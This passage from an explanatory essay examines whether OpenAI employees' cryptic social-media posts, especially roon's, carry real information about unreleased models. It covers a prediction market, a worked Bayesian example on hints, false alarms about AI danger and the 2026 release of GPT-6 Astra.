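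The guesses about Astra's release date were based on much less evidence. An OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, and people treated the post as a clue to when Astra would arrive. Some resorted to numerology to find a date. "We all need to touch grass man," one person replied. Axios doesn't name the employee, so there is no reason to assume it was roon.

Even readers who correctly inferred what the employee believed might have gotten the release date wrong. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. An employee who learned the planned date before that decision could have leaked it in good faith and still been wrong.

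In the first days of September, OpenAI said directly that Astra would be out soon. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman also openly discussed the US government's voluntary review of the model. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The staged release gave businesses time to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

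Astra was a very strong model. OpenAI's launch posts, which NDTV (2026) reproduces, report the best results yet on ARC-AGI 3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. Both are harder successors to the tests that made o3 famous. Epoch AI announced Tier 4 the day after OpenAI presented o3, because it expected to need problems that could occupy a whole mathematics department.

This time OpenAI's leaders made the largest claims, and they made them openly. Axios (2026) reported that Altman told selected customers at a preview he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Anonymous accounts had said much the same in January 2025 about a model that nobody could find. OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view "we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI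 launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

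## Do the hints inform anyone, and do they do harm?

The closest thing to a direct test of roon's stranger posts is the prediction market that resolved to no at the end of 2024. It ran on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on other users' questions. Its creator wanted to find out whether the posts were worth decoding.

### What the market tested

The rules of *Is any Silly Roon Tweet from 2024 actually cool insider info* required somebody to prove, to the creator's satisfaction and before the year ended, that at least one post which made no sense at first glance was really inside information about OpenAI. The information also had to be "cool". A post about oranges would not count if it turned out to mean that OpenAI's cafeteria had stopped serving them. When a trader asked how cool the information had to be, the creator suggested something a journalist would consider a scoop or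 a trader could use to make a substantial profit. Gibberish that roon had copied from an unreleased model would probably not have qualified either, although only an insider could have posted it.

Nobody proved that any post met these conditions, which is weak evidence that roon's nonsense is just nonsense. Roon and his colleagues were best placed to prove a yes, but they could have lost their jobs for doing so. The market's creator alone judged the result and admitted that the judgement was subjective. The traders also disagreed about which posts were nonsense, and one who started collecting examples from roon's timeline found far too many. The market was also tiny. Its 34 traders bet about 2,188 units of play money, or roughly $22 at a hundred units to the dollar, and at one point a bet worth ten cents moved the price of a yes from 15% to 17%.

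The creator also said that roon had "definitely communicated insider information in non-nonsense tweets". The creator gave no examples, but roon's flat statement in December 2023 that there was no GPT-4.5 would be a fair one. If the creator is right, people looking for news from roon will learn more from the posts that make sense than from decoding the others.

But even a post with a fairly clear meaning can be hard to score. In December 2023 roon wrote, "Great minds discuss flops; average minds discuss data; small minds discuss architecture." Flops are arithmetic operations, so he was ranking computing power above training data, and both above model design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied that this would not age well. In August 2025, after twenty months of new models, traders were split almost evenly on a second Manifold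 market, *Will Roon's Tweet about various great minds discussing flops age well*, which stood at 46%. Its creator planned to settle any unclear result with a poll on X.

### Why outsiders learn little from a sincere hint

Suppose that OpenAI's employees never bluff, so that whenever they post excitedly, something at work has really excited them. Suppose also that an outsider looks back over 100 fortnights, 20 of which ended in a major release. Excited posts came before 90% of the releases, but they also appeared in 60% of the other fortnights. These numbers are invented, and they give the following counts:

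| | Major release | No major release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited posts | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| No excited posts | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before looking at X, the outsider should put the chance of a release in any given fortnight at 20%. If staff post excitedly, the fortnight is one of the 66 in the first row, of which 18 ended in a release, so the chance rises to about 27%. The posts came before nearly every release, and nobody lied, but the outsider has learned very little. In the other 48 fortnights, the staff might have been excited about an experiment that reached the public a year later, or one that stopped working the following week.

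Silence would be better evidence than excited posts. Only 2 of the 34 quiet fortnights ended in a release, so the chance of a release falls from 20% to about 6% when nobody posts excitedly. But people on X rarely mention that OpenAI's staff have been quiet.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common excited posts are before a release than at other times. Here the ratio is 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, which is 27% again. If excited posts had appeared in only 10% of ordinary fortnights, the ratio would be 9 and the chance of a release would rise to 69%, so an employee who is rarely excited is a much better source than one who often is.

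Repetition can make a weak hint look strong. Suppose ten accounts repeat one employee's post, and a reader treats them as ten independent hints. The reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and ends up about 94% sure of a release, when the evidence supports only 27%. Nobody appears to have counted the real rates for OpenAI's staff, so their hints could be more or less informative than in this example. Anyone who claims that an employee's hints are reliable needs to count the excited posts that weren't followed by a release.

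### Who created the hype?

In January 2025, when Altman complained that the hype on Twitter was out of control, the aggregator account Chubby took it as an insult. Its long reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #101* (2025), told Altman that the hype came from him and his employees, not from "the community". Chubby listed the strawberry photographs, Altman's recent poem about the singularity, his blog post predicting superintelligence within a few thousand days, and employees' public musings about which maths problems people could still solve before AI solved everything.

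Some of these examples are better than others. The strawberries were a vaguepost, but the blog post openly made a prediction with a rough date, which readers can hold Altman to. The remark Chubby cited about AI's "Godlike" power came from the White House national security adviser, not OpenAI. Chubby also can't fairly ignore the community's role, since most people who read the rumours got them from aggregator accounts.

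But Chubby was right on the main point. Mowshowitz didn't object to Altman's denial itself, but he thought the need for it reflected the problem Chubby described. He also noted that the person complaining saw the hype as a sign of hope rather than danger. Anonymous accounts invented the story of the frightening secret model, but people at OpenAI had spent months giving readers reasons to believe something like it.

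By December 2024, OpenAI's style was already a joke in the industry. That month Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, posted a list of parodies of AI companies, which Language Log reproduced in *More AI satire*. In his parody of OpenAI, the company promises "big tings coming!!" and asks for likes and subscriptions. He was just as rude about his own employer. In that parody, DeepMind's researchers have simulated a rat's brain that can play four-dimensional chess, and they aren't sure why.

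In the employees' defence, they may simply be excited. People who work long hours on something they expect to change the world will probably post about it without a marketing department asking them to. If employees expect readers to treat every post as company messaging, they will also move their discussions into private chats, where outsiders cannot hear them or argue back. This problem came up in July 2026 in a dispute over Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Curran (2026) had reported his appointment to OpenAI in June, in *OpenAI is hiring Dean Ball as their Head of Strategic Futures*.

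That would be a real loss. Axios calls X "the de facto AI town square", and X has built an AI timeline for people trying to keep up. Mowshowitz credited roon's post about idle anxiety with starting "a relatively good discussion of key questions", but that post made an argument other people could attack. If suspicious readers drove the cryptic posts into private chats, outsiders would lose little more than some jokes. It is also more reasonable to suspect company messaging from a head of strategic futures than from an engineer joking late at night, though a head of strategic futures can have opinions of his own.

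### Crying wolf

Yudkowsky made a more serious accusation during the January 2025 episode. According to Ruthenis, he argued that raising false alarms helps OpenAI by keeping its supporters excited and by training sceptics to dismiss anything alarming. In his view, if an employee who had seen something dangerous later posted about it under a pen name, nobody would believe it.

The second effect occurs even if nobody planned it, because readers who have seen enough false alarms will discount the next one. Ruthenis, who leaned slightly towards thinking that OpenAI had planned the episode, took its childishness as a sign that the company was not close to AGI, since a company that saw a clear path there would not need such tricks. That is a decent argument against the rumour, but it doesn't make readers any more likely to believe later warnings.

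In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies thought their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Gary Marcus (2026) responded the same day in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*. He allowed that "as ever some of this may be PR", but thought that some of it reflected genuine fear. He called on AI companies to withdraw all agents with internet access until they had adequate safety measures.

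So the discounting that Yudkowsky described does occur, and "as ever" suggests that it has become a habit for Marcus. But he discounted the warning only a little and still acted on it. He is only one reader, and he has worried about reckless AI models for years, so he needed less persuading than most. His article also slightly exaggerated the story. Mills had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, whereas Marcus wrote that dozens of employees were "freaking out".

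Other warnings that autumn were explicit. In September, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", and added that he was not sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned hours later and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Clark's willingness to sign his doubts with his name and job title and Coxon's resignation don't prove that they were right, but readers at least know who is speaking and what they are worried about.

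False alarms probably do most harm to people who cannot do this. A worried employee who posts under a pen name to avoid being fired looks just like Satoshi or Riley Coyote did in January 2025. Even an official warning can also sound like advertising once readers see worry as part of a company's usual style. In Krier's parody, Anthropic announces that "we are very worried" in the same list where OpenAI promises big things.

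### Claims that nobody outside can check

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model. In the past, OpenAI usually released something eventually, and people could compare it with the rumours. If companies start to withhold their strongest models permanently, as the employees in Mills's story wanted, outsiders may never be able to make that comparison. It would then be hard to tell a true claim about a dangerous hidden model from an invented one.

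Companies have good reasons for secrecy, including safety, and a claim that outsiders can't check may still be true. A journalist can partly check such a claim by asking two dozen people separately and comparing their accounts. Readers of a cryptic post can't do that, so it usually makes sense for them not to change their opinion.

Ruthenis admitted half-believing the January rumours for a while, and concluded that following OpenAI freakouts on Twitter is a "colossal, utterly pointless waste of your time". In the same post, Ruthenis advised the many readers alarmed by Gwern's viral comment to keep its explanation of how reasoning models could help train better ones, because that argument didn't depend on leaks. They should drop the belief that leaks from OpenAI had already confirmed it. This is a good way to treat most insider posts, because readers can judge the arguments for themselves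 without relying on hints that only a few people can confirm.

### Did fast progress prove the hints right?

By late 2026 the enthusiasts had a strong reply to all this, because AI had progressed faster than almost anyone expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, were much too cautious, and so was the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who heard them predict something within six months, and assumed it would take between six and 18, would have done pretty well.

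The gap was largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

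The excitement at OpenAI carried some information about the pace of research. An outsider who noticed in early 2025 that the company's staff were euphoric, and concluded that progress was about to speed up, would have been closer to the truth than the superforecasters.

That doesn't make the specific claims right. The self-styled insiders wrote in January 2025 that superintelligence was weeks away. Even if readers triple that time, the same generous margin they allow the company leaders, it should have arrived that spring. Only the year connects GPT-6 Astra to the model the insiders said OpenAI would hold back until 2026. Axios' description of agents as "a true replacement for human workers" hasn't held up either, since Todd finds no large effects on employment or GDP so far.

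Giving people credit for general optimism is also a problem, because those who are always optimistic about AI will look wise whenever it speeds up, even though their optimism doesn't help anyone predict when that will next happen. The company leaders earned their good marks by making predictions that Todd could compare with events, which isn't possible with a hint such as a photograph of strawberries.

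### What roon has said about hype

Although people often try to decode roon's posts, he has said little about vagueposting as a practice. When he criticized "hype bros" in December 2023 and complained in 2024 about misread and deleted posts, he blamed readers. He does not discuss whether OpenAI benefits from their guesses or whether its employees should write more clearly.

His position isn't entirely consistent, since he has also asked readers to give a remark extra weight because he worked at OpenAI. That is fair for a serious post, but he can't be very surprised when people give a joke the same weight. Readers have to guess whether a post is serious, and he sometimes makes that difficult on purpose.

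He has been far more open about AI in general. When Altman said in January 2025 that AI might require changes to the social contract, the investor Marc Andreessen answered, "Absolutely not." roon sided with Altman, his boss, in a reply that Mowshowitz preserved. He argued that society changes whenever the means of production change drastically, and that "Feudalism did not survive the Industrial Revolution." Anyone can make or dispute this historical argument without access to an unreleased model.

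In June 2026 he posted that most intelligent people cannot stomach the prospect of AGI. That probably explains some of the disbelief in AGI, given how badly the experts in Todd's review underestimated progress. But it is a poor answer to somebody who doubts a particular rumour, because a person can find AGI believable and still want a reason to trust an anonymous account's prediction about next week.

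His profile has changed as well. In March 2024 Mowshowitz recalled that it had once included the line from *Dune* that the spice must flow, which he took to mean that AI development should just go ahead. In October 2026 the profile had a line about pacing the frontier, which means controlling how quickly the most capable models advance. If roon meant it, his view on one of the biggest questions in AI had changed a lot. But a profile line comes without an argument or a thread of replies, and roon's are often jokes.
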